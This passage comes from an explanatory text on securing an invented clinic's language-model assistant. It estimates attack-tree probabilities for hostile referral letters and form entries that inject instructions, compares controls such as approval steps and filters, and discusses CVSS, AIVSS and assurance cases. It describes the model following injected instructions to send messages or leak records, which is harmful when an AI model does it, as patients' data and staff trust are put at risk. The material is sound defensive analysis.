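A filter in the loader that stops half the letters that now get through would cut the first step to 0.25 and the total to 0.05. An approval step before each message might cut the third step to 0.05 and the total to 0.01.

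The approval step also protects the tool from attacks that arrive by other paths. A patient could hide an instruction in an online form that staff copy into the patient's record. The text would then reach the prompt through the patient-record interface, bypassing the loader's filter. Suppose this path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04.

| Control | Letter | Record | Either path |
|---|---|---|---|
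| None | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.136 |
| Loader filter | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| Approval step | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

If the clinic can add only one control, it should choose the approval step. Adding the filter as well gives a small further reduction, which might not be worth the false alarms. The last column assumes the two paths are independent, but they probably aren't, because the same model processes both texts.

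### Correlated steps and repeated attempts

When steps affect each other, the analyst needs the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded:

P = P(loaded) × P(followed, if loaded) × P(sent, if loaded and followed)

This can reverse the choice of control. The clinic might have estimated 0.05 for the approval step by showing staff clumsy test messages. But an attacker whose letter gets past the loader and manipulates the model may also write a convincing message. If staff approved 30% of such convincing messages, the path would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, slightly higher than with the filter.

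The filter's figure could be wrong for the same reason. If the filter stops only crude letters that the model would have ignored anyway, the persuasive ones still get through. If the model has a 0.8 chance of following those, the result is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as with no filter.

Attackers can try more than once, and *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) points out that extra attempts typically raise the chance of reaching the next stage. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

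| Control | 1 letter | 20 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.88 | Over 0.99 |
| Loader filter | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Approval step | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

The filter halves the risk from one letter but makes almost no difference against a hundred. Retries can also change the order of the findings. Suppose a forged change of address has a 0.2 chance of success but can be tried only once, because the patient would notice. It would rank above a single hostile letter (0.10) but far below twenty of them (0.88).

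Sending the same letter twenty times would be less effective than the table suggests, because it would often fail for the same reason each time. The clinic can also reduce the number of attempts by blocking a sender after the first suspicious letter. But if a fixed rule lets the tool write only to addresses in the patient's record, sending more letters doesn't improve the attacker's chances at all, unless the attacker can change the record.

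### Putting the control where paths meet

Both paths depend on the model following instructions in text from outsiders, which the clinic can't fix. But the clinic can put the approval step in the orchestrator, which every tool call has to pass through. Nagaraja and Bahsi call such places choke points and recommend looking for them because one control there can disrupt several attacks.

Cost or ownership may also make the flawed component a bad place for a control. Retraining the model would cost far more than adding a screen to the orchestrator, and a supplier may take months to change its product. Approval, however, takes staff time. If staff send 60 messages a day and spend 15 seconds checking each, the clinic loses 15 minutes of work a day.

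Relying on a choke point leaves the original flaw in place. The approval step does not prevent a false dose from appearing in an on-screen answer. If the clinic later added a tool for booking appointments and forgot to require approval, the same letters could cause the model to misuse it. The clinic should therefore keep the finding about the model open and note which control protects against the flaw.

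### Separating privileges and adding redundancy

In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) found little advice on how to arrange the parts of an AI system securely. They searched 1,161 academic articles and kept three, all summaries of other studies. None of the 42 documents they checked from organisations such as NIST and MITRE met their criteria.

From the three articles they extracted 16 guidelines. Only half give security as a reason, and the others concern matters such as ethics, performance or ease of maintenance. Several are still useful to the clinic:

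- Include a switch that turns the AI's decisions into suggestions for a person to review.
- Control access to the model's outputs and identify everyone who uses them.
- Run several different models, or several copies of one model, and watch for disagreements.
- Keep a bill of materials.

Schneider and colleagues were surprised to find no guideline specifically for business logic, the part of a system that acts on the model's output. Most of the clinic's repairs belong in this part. Later work has begun to fill the gap. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider four controls in their tree for orchestration errors: a list of permitted tasks, a fixed order of steps, integrity checks on data passed between stages, and signed replies from agents. By their scoring, these controls alone reduce the severity from 7.5 to 5.3, as much as protecting every entry point to the orchestrator does.

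Separating privileges means giving each part only the access its job requires. The clinic could apply David C's rule by having the orchestrator withhold the message-sending tool whenever the prompt contains text from an outsider. A hostile letter could then influence an answer but could not cause the system to send a message during that request. This would be less convenient for a receptionist, who would have to write any reminder based on a hospital's letter herself.

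Redundancy gives limited protection against prompt injection. Suppose three different models each have an independent 0.4 chance of following a hostile instruction, and the orchestrator acts when at least two agree. The chance of a harmful action is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, only slightly below the 0.4 for a single model, and the clinic has to run three. Requiring all three to agree cuts the chance to 0.4³ = 0.064. But if each model handles an ordinary request correctly 95% of the time, all three will do so only 86% of the time, so staff would see nearly three times as many failures.

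Even these figures are optimistic, because models with similar training are likely to be misled by similar letters. Identical copies protect better against a crash, or an intruder who has altered one copy of the weights, than against such letters.

### What CVSS measures and misses

CVSS works well for a flaw like the one in PyTorch, because an analyst can tell from the code whether an attacker needs a login and what the attacker could then read or change. Many organisations already use CVSS scores to schedule updates, so a flaw in the clinic's inference server can go into the same queue as one in its email software.

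CVSS works less well when the attack depends on a model's behaviour. It doesn't measure how often a model follows a hostile instruction, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries can score the same as one that always works. Nagaraja and Bahsi add that version 3.1 cannot directly describe prompts that run up large bills, or agents that call each other in endless loops. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites critics who note that weaknesses in AI platforms can change as the system drifts, while a score stays the same.

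A base score also leaves out what the component is connected to. Organisations can adjust scores for their own environment, but this takes work, and analysts may disagree, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average CVSS 4.0 scores for flaws in agent skills. Command injection averaged 4.16 and prompt injection 3.57, but data exposure averaged only 1.84 and supply-chain flaws 2.30. A language-model judge still flagged the skills in the two low-scoring groups as suspicious. *SkillVetBench* concludes that CVSS misses instructions that leak data or fetch code while the skill runs. That is plausible, but the judge may also have flagged harmless skills.

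Switching to another general method doesn't remove the problem. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same attacks with CVSS 3.1 and with the OWASP Risk Rating, which also includes the attacker's skill as a factor. One attack was medium under CVSS and low under OWASP's method. Under OWASP's method, an attack that scored 33.1 was medium while another that scored 32.1 was high, because the label comes from separate bands for likelihood and impact, not from their product.

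### Scores designed for AI agents

OWASP is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with a CVSS score and adds factors for an agent's autonomy. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied version 0.5 to a protocol that lets agents make payments:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2 × ThM × MF

AARS is the sum of the agentic factors, on a scale from 0 to 10. ThM adjusts for how mature the threat is, and MF adjusts for existing mitigations. The paper uses 0.97 for ThM and 1.0 for MF.

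One threat had a CVSS score of 8.9 and an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies an AARS of about 4. AIVSS averages CVSS and AARS, so it exceeds the CVSS score only when AARS is higher than CVSS. The AARS factors are meant to show how autonomy amplifies a risk, but here they lowered the score. *Beyond the Mandate* defends averaging on the grounds that it keeps the result between 0 and 10 and weights both scores equally. However, a team that ranked AIVSS and CVSS scores in one list could fix agent flaws later than equally serious ordinary ones.

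*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the newer version to 19 March 2026. This version covers ten core risks, including tool misuse, memory manipulation and cascading failures. The system has not reached version 1.0 and may still change, so the clinic should record the version and the individual ratings beside any AIVSS score.

### The clinic's order of repairs

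The clinic can use CVSS for its open-source software and attack trees for paths that depend on the model. An invented order might be:

| Order | Repair | Component | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update PyTorch | Inference server | Known flaw, quick repair |
| 2 | Make the account read-only | Patient-record interface | Fixed rule, no effect on staff |
| 3 | Allow only addresses in the record | Message-sending tool | Fixed rule that retries don't weaken |
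| 4 | Require approval for each message | Orchestrator | Covers every path to the tool |
| 5 | Withhold the tool when outside text is in the prompt | Orchestrator | Strong protection, but less convenient |
| 6 | Filter letters | Document loader | Covers one path and causes false alarms |

If the assistant sent reminders overnight, with nobody there to approve them, the fifth repair would have to come before the fourth.

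## Using component findings in a security assurance case

After the repairs, the clinic's manager has to decide whether staff can use the assistant with real patients. A list of repaired flaws covers only the problems somebody looked for, so it isn't enough for that decision. An assurance case starts with the claim the manager wants to rely on and connects it to test results and other evidence. The manager can then see which parts of the claim are supported and which are assumptions.

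### Claims, arguments and evidence

The idea comes from safety engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An assurance case extends this to other properties, such as security. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, describe its three elements:

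- A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or of one of its parts.
- Evidence is the factual basis for a claim, such as a test result.
- An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

For example, the clinic claims that its patient-record interface cannot change a record. The evidence is that the database refused a saved "delete" query in all 20 tests. The argument is that the database checks the account's permissions for every query, so the refusal doesn't depend on the query's wording. If the interface had instead blocked queries containing words on a list of dangerous words, the same 20 refusals would be much weaker evidence.

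Bloomfield and colleagues list five steps for getting from a broad claim to evidence. The examples here are from the clinic.

| Step | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make a vague claim precise | Replace "secure" with a list of things nobody can do |
| Decomposition | Divide a claim into parts | Make a separate claim about each component |
| Substitution | Replace a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object | Test a copy of the assistant instead of the live one |
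| Calculation or proof | Compute or prove a value | Work out the highest failure rate consistent with 50 successful tests |
| Evidence incorporation | Attach evidence that directly supports a claim | Record the version number that the inference server reports |

Each step can have a side claim that explains why the step is valid. Substitution needs one here because the clinic tested a copy of the assistant with invented patients. The side claim is that the copy has the same software versions, settings and permissions as the live assistant. If an administrator made the interface's account read-only on the copy but forgot to do so on the live system, the manager's conclusion would be wrong even though every test result was accurate.

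### Dividing the top claim

The clinic's top claim is that staff can use the assistant to look up guidelines and records and send reminders, and that nobody can use it to read a record without permission, change a record, or send a message staff have not approved. The claim is this specific because "the assistant is secure" would be too vague to test.

The clinic also has to decide what "the assistant" includes. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that designers who draw the system boundary too tightly leave some of the risks they are responsible for unaddressed, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for things they can't control. The clinic puts its ten components and its procedure for changing a patient's address inside the boundary, and leaves the model hub and the other hospitals outside.

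Long notes that safety cases usually concern the intended use of a system, not its use by an attacker. A security case has to cover both. Evidence that the assistant handles ordinary letters correctly, for instance, doesn't show how it will handle a hostile one.

The top claim then divides into three kinds of claim:

- Each component has the security properties that the system needs from it.
- The connections between components do not create a new way to cause harm.
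- The map includes every component and connection that could affect the top claim.

The completeness claim supports the other two, since the clinic can't test a component or connection that it doesn't know about.

Some properties, such as safety, belong to a whole system and have no direct equivalent for a single component. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend setting requirements for the whole service first and then assigning them to its parts. In the clinic, "no message reaches the wrong person" becomes four requirements. The front end must supply the right patient number, the orchestrator must get approval, the message-sending tool must write only to addresses in the record, and the clerk must confirm each new address with the patient. An analyst who started with the tool alone might have overlooked the need for the clerk's check.

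### Autonomous vehicles in 2020

Bloomfield and colleagues outlined an assurance case for an experimental self-driving vehicle. It covers how much trust the vehicle needs, whether the vehicle deserves that trust when first deployed, and whether it will still deserve it as its environment and the threats change. The case then divides the vehicle into components based on its architecture. For each component, the case must show that the requirements are valid, that the component meets them now, and that it will keep meeting them for a stated period.

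The argument was weakest at the learned components, such as those that recognise objects in camera images. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the best available methods for verifying machine learning were too immature to support claims about a component's behaviour. One method checks pointwise robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the output. Passing this check doesn't show that the vehicle is robust on real roads, where it meets inputs that nobody checked. Bloomfield and colleagues also thought some vision algorithms might be impossible to verify for the properties that matter to safety.

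Engineers can reduce the trust that a learned component needs by adding a safety monitor, a simpler component that detects when the system is close to an unsafe state and takes over. This works only if they can describe a region of behaviour that is both safe and useful, and if the monitor can detect a departure from that region in time for the system to recover.

The clinic's rule about addresses is a monitor of this kind. "Correct doses" is much harder to describe than "addresses in the patient's record", so the clinic has no comparable monitor for medical advice. Instead, it excludes medical advice from the stated use and requires a clinician to check any dose in an answer.

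### Changes since 2020

Developers of the most capable AI models have since taken up the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier training run using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

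Verifying what a model has learned is still a problem. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), so it relies heavily on restricting what the model can access. This approach resembles the advice to vehicle engineers in 2020, although OpenAI applies it to far more capable systems.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects companies to base their cases on unprincipled judgements and, under pressure to keep going, to win approval for dangerous models. His objection applies less to the clinic's case, which doesn't claim that the model will behave well. But the clinic's manager will also be under pressure to approve a finished product.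 The clinic can guard against this by writing down, before the final tests, which results would stop the launch.

### The clinic's case

The table gives a short version of the case, with invented evidence.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Only staff can log in, and each request carries the right patient number | Tests of the patient list | Nobody has tested the login page |
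| Orchestrator | No message leaves without approval of its exact text | Code review and 50 attempted bypasses | Staff may approve without reading |
| Language model | The server loads the file that the clinic fine-tuned | Signed hash | Unknown training data |
| Fine-tuning data | Only two people can add letters | Failed attempts from other accounts | They may accept a forged letter |
| Inference server | It has no known flaws and cannot overwrite the model | Version check and write test | Unpublished flaws |
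| Document loader | Hidden text and letters from unknown senders do not go straight into the index | Test files | Untested file formats |
| Retrieval index | Users find only passages that they may read | Searches for marked sentences | Wrong labels on the original documents |
| Patient-record interface | It cannot edit records or exceed the user's permissions | Refused queries | Flaws in the supplier's code |
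| Message-sending tool | It writes only to addresses in the record | Code review and tests of unusual cases | A wrong address in the record |
| Logs | Only the IT contractor can read them, and they display as plain text | Display test | Nobody has tested who can read them |
| Connections | No path leads from an outsider to a forbidden action | Traced paths and several days of whole-system tests | Combinations that nobody tried |
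| Completeness | The map includes every relevant part | Comparison with the bill of materials | Parts missing from both |

Writing the case exposes a gap in the earlier work. The clinic examined eight components individually but looked at the front end and the logs only as part of a path. The claims about those two components are therefore partly unsupported, and the manager should wait until somebody has tried to log in without authorization and to open the logs from an ordinary account.

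The tests showed that the model sometimes follows instructions in letters, so the table includes no claim that it ignores them. The argument instead relies on rules that limit what the model's output can do, so much of the case depends on the approval step. If staff approved messages without reading them, the clinic would lose its main protection against a hostile letter causing a record to leak.

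### Combining ten probabilities

Suppose the analyst judges that each of the ten component claims has a 0.95 probability of being true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is:

P = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Without independence, the probability can lie anywhere in this range:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50 ≤ P ≤ 0.95

Each of the ten claims has a 0.05 probability of being false. If no two claims could be false at the same time, these probabilities would add up to a 0.50 probability that at least one claim is false. If the claims could only be false together, that probability would be 0.05.

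Some claims will probably fail together, because the clinic tested several components on the same copy of the assistant, and a wrong setting on that copy could undermine several claims at once. This correlation puts the combined probability above 0.60 but also means one mistake could do more damage to the case. Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. The clinic has no such data, so it should report the range.

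To be sure of a combined probability of at least 0.95 however the claims depend on each other, the clinic would need a probability of 0.995 for each one. Such a precise figure is hard to justify. Even the 0.95 given to each claim is a judgement, and another analyst might reasonably have chosen 0.9, which would lower the combined probability to about 0.35 if the claims are independent.

Secure components can combine insecurely, so the claim about connections could remain uncertain even if every component claim were certain. Suppose all ten component claims are certain, the claim about connections has a probability of 0.7, and the completeness claim has a probability of 0.8. The probability that the whole argument holds is then between 0.5 and 0.7, and further tests of individual components can't raise it.

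This can help the clinic decide what to test next. If each component claim has a probability of 0.95 and all the claims are independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34. Raising one component claim from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase this to about 0.35, while raising the claim about connections from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase it to about 0.38. Another day spent tracing paths may therefore raise the probability more than another day spent on the record interface.

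### Testing completeness

OpenAI's proposal includes a check on whether its account of the remaining risks is complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the proposal, thezvi worries about relying on a list of risks. The same worry applies to a map of components, since nobody can prove that a list is complete, but a reviewer can look for omissions in several ways.

The reviewer tests the map by **replaying known vulnerabilities**, tracing a published attack from where it enters to where it does harm. The map fails if it is missing any step of the attack. It passes for the PyTorch flaw, because a malicious file can travel from the model hub through flows 17 and 20 to the inference server. It fails for EchoLeak, in which the employee's browser leaked data by requesting an image from an outside address, because none of the clinic's twenty flows goes from a staff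 browser to the internet. The clinic should add that flow and then stop the front end from loading outside images.

Attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description also can't be traced on the map, because it doesn't show where the clinic's tool descriptions come from. If a supplier can change those descriptions, the map needs another flow into the orchestrator.

Someone who didn't draw the reference architecture should choose the attacks used to test it. A random sample from the vulnerability databases would contain mostly ordinary programming mistakes, so the reviewer should add attacks that were described in research papers but never received a CVE number. Even if 30 randomly chosen vulnerabilities all fit the architecture, the share of vulnerabilities that don't fit could still be almost 10%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

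**Use a second analyst.** A second person draws the system without seeing the first map. If the analysts list n₁ and n₂ elements and have m in common, a standard estimate of the true number is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations. The clinic's first map has 34 elements. Suppose the second has 30, of which 27 are also on the first. The estimated total is 34 × 30 ÷ 27 ≈ 38 elements. The two maps together contain 37, so the analysts have probably missed about one. The three elements found only on the second map might be a nightly backup of the index, a script that installs updates, and a phone on which the IT contractor receives alerts.

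The formula assumes that the analysts miss things independently. If both relied on the same out-of-date document, they would probably miss the same parts, and the estimate would be too low. The second analyst should therefore start from different evidence, such as a record of network traffic or a list of active accounts.

The analysts can also compare the threats they found. In Scandariato and colleagues' experiment, student teams using simple diagrams found 36% of the applicable threats on average. Two such teams would together find about 59% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they overlooked the same kinds of threat.

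To estimate how many flaws the analysts can find, someone who will not take part in the search adds harmless ones to the test copy. These might include an account with write access to the model folder, a passage with no access label, and a connection from the logs to an unlisted machine. If the analysts find eight out of ten, their detection rate for flaws like these is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97%. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Whoever planted the flaws should keep a list and remove them all afterwards.

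The map should also include the evaluation environment, where the team tests its model. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The 2026 incidents in laboratories' own tests show that the evaluation environment should be treated as a component in its own right.

### Changes that reopen the case

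An assurance case describes the system at a particular time. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats appears. The clinic can agree in advance which claims to review again after each kind of change.

| Event | Claims to review |
|---|---|
| A new tool or a wider permission | The tool, the orchestrator, every path to the tool, and completeness |
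| A new model or another round of fine-tuning | The language model and every test that depended on its behaviour |
| A new source of documents | The loader, the index and the paths from that source |
| A software update | The updated component and the data formats it shares with others |
| A newly published vulnerability | The component that contains the affected software |
| An incident | The claims that it contradicts, and completeness if its path was not on the map |
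| A year without any of these | Completeness |

Unlike a change to the login page's colours, a new line in the orchestrator's standing instructions needs a review, because it could affect how the model treats a letter even though no software has changed.

### The standards and legal requirements

The most finished of the current documents is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European standards organisation ETSI published in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It sets out 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to end of life, so it divides the work by stage rather than by component. But it also requires an inventory of assets, including their interdependencies and connections, which the clinic's map and bill of materials could supply. A companion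 document explains how to assess whether a system meets the standard.

NIST's control overlays are less advanced. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, proposes five overlays:

- Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model.
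- Using and fine-tuning predictive AI.
- Using a single AI agent.
- Using several AI agents together.
- Security controls for AI developers.

NIST organizes the overlays by how AI is used, but they will also address specific components, including training and test data, model weights and configuration settings, so they are the closest of these documents to a component-based method. The clinic would need the first and third overlays. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, it listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers the general method and predictive AI, so neither of the clinic's overlays had a public draft. NIST renamed the project that month because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, so a search for the old title may miss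 newer documents.

NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework organises security by outcomes, such as protecting systems and detecting attacks. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* describes the profile as a draft and the overlays as a complement that gives more guidance on implementation. A team could use the profile to decide which outcomes it needs and the overlays to choose controls for them.

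Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions attacks on training data, pre-trained components and inputs, but it doesn't require providers to divide a system into components. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An assistant that only looks up records and sends reminders may not be high-risk, so a European clinic should get legal advice before it plans around either date.

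OpenAI's proposal is voluntary, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that it covers only training by reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The proposal groups its technical safeguards by kind of protection (alignment training, containment and monitoring), although the details refer to components such as training datasets, the isolated environments where models run, and records of agents' activity. The clinic could copy one recommendation directly by storing its logs so that nobody can alter or delete an entry.

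### Evidence from suppliers

The clinic can't inspect everything its case depends on, so it needs evidence from the model's developer and its other suppliers. This evidence supports a claim only if it concerns the same version, settings and use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models explain why their models pose no unacceptable risk, but it excludes companies that build products on those models. The clinic still couldn't tell from a good explanation whether someone could use a referral letter to gain access to patients' records.

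ETSI assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys it. The clinic is both because it fine-tuned the model and runs the assistant. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which affects what the clinic can expect from the original model's developer.

| Evidence from the developer | ETSI's wording | Use in the clinic's case | What the clinic still has to do |
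|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model's components | Shall release | Shows that the download is the developer's file | Hash the fine-tuned file |
| Threats that the developer cannot resolve | Shall communicate | Adds attacks to the analysis | Find controls for them |
| Design documents, including sources of training data | Shall keep, should share | Helps to trace a poisoned source | State an assumption if the developer will not share them |
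| Results of security tests | Should share | Suggests which weaknesses to test | Repeat the tests on the fine-tuned model |
| Early access to new versions | Should support operators, for example in this way | Allows tests before a change | Reopen the affected claims |

A developer could therefore meet all the requirements without sharing its test results or most of its documents. ETSI also notes that some of the developer's duties apply less well to open-source models, so a clinic that downloads a model from a public hub may get very little of this material. If an operator chooses a poorly documented model, as the clinic did, ETSI requires it to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it.

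Fine-tuning limits the value of the developer's evidence, because the developer tested the original weights and the clinic has changed them. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The clinic should do this after fine-tuning, with its own prompts and tools. A developer may also refuse to reveal details that would help attackers. In that case, an independent tester could examine the details in confidence and tell the clinic what the tests covered and which version they used.

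The clinic should also send evidence to its suppliers. It can send the model's developer the test letter whose instructions the model sometimes followed, along with the prompt and settings but no patients' details. The developer can then add the letter to its tests for the next version. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which the clinic can follow when it submits its report.

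The clinic's staff need some of the same information. ETSI requires operators to tell users about threats that the developer could not resolve. The receptionist should know that a letter can influence what the assistant writes, because the assurance case depends on her reading each message before approving it.
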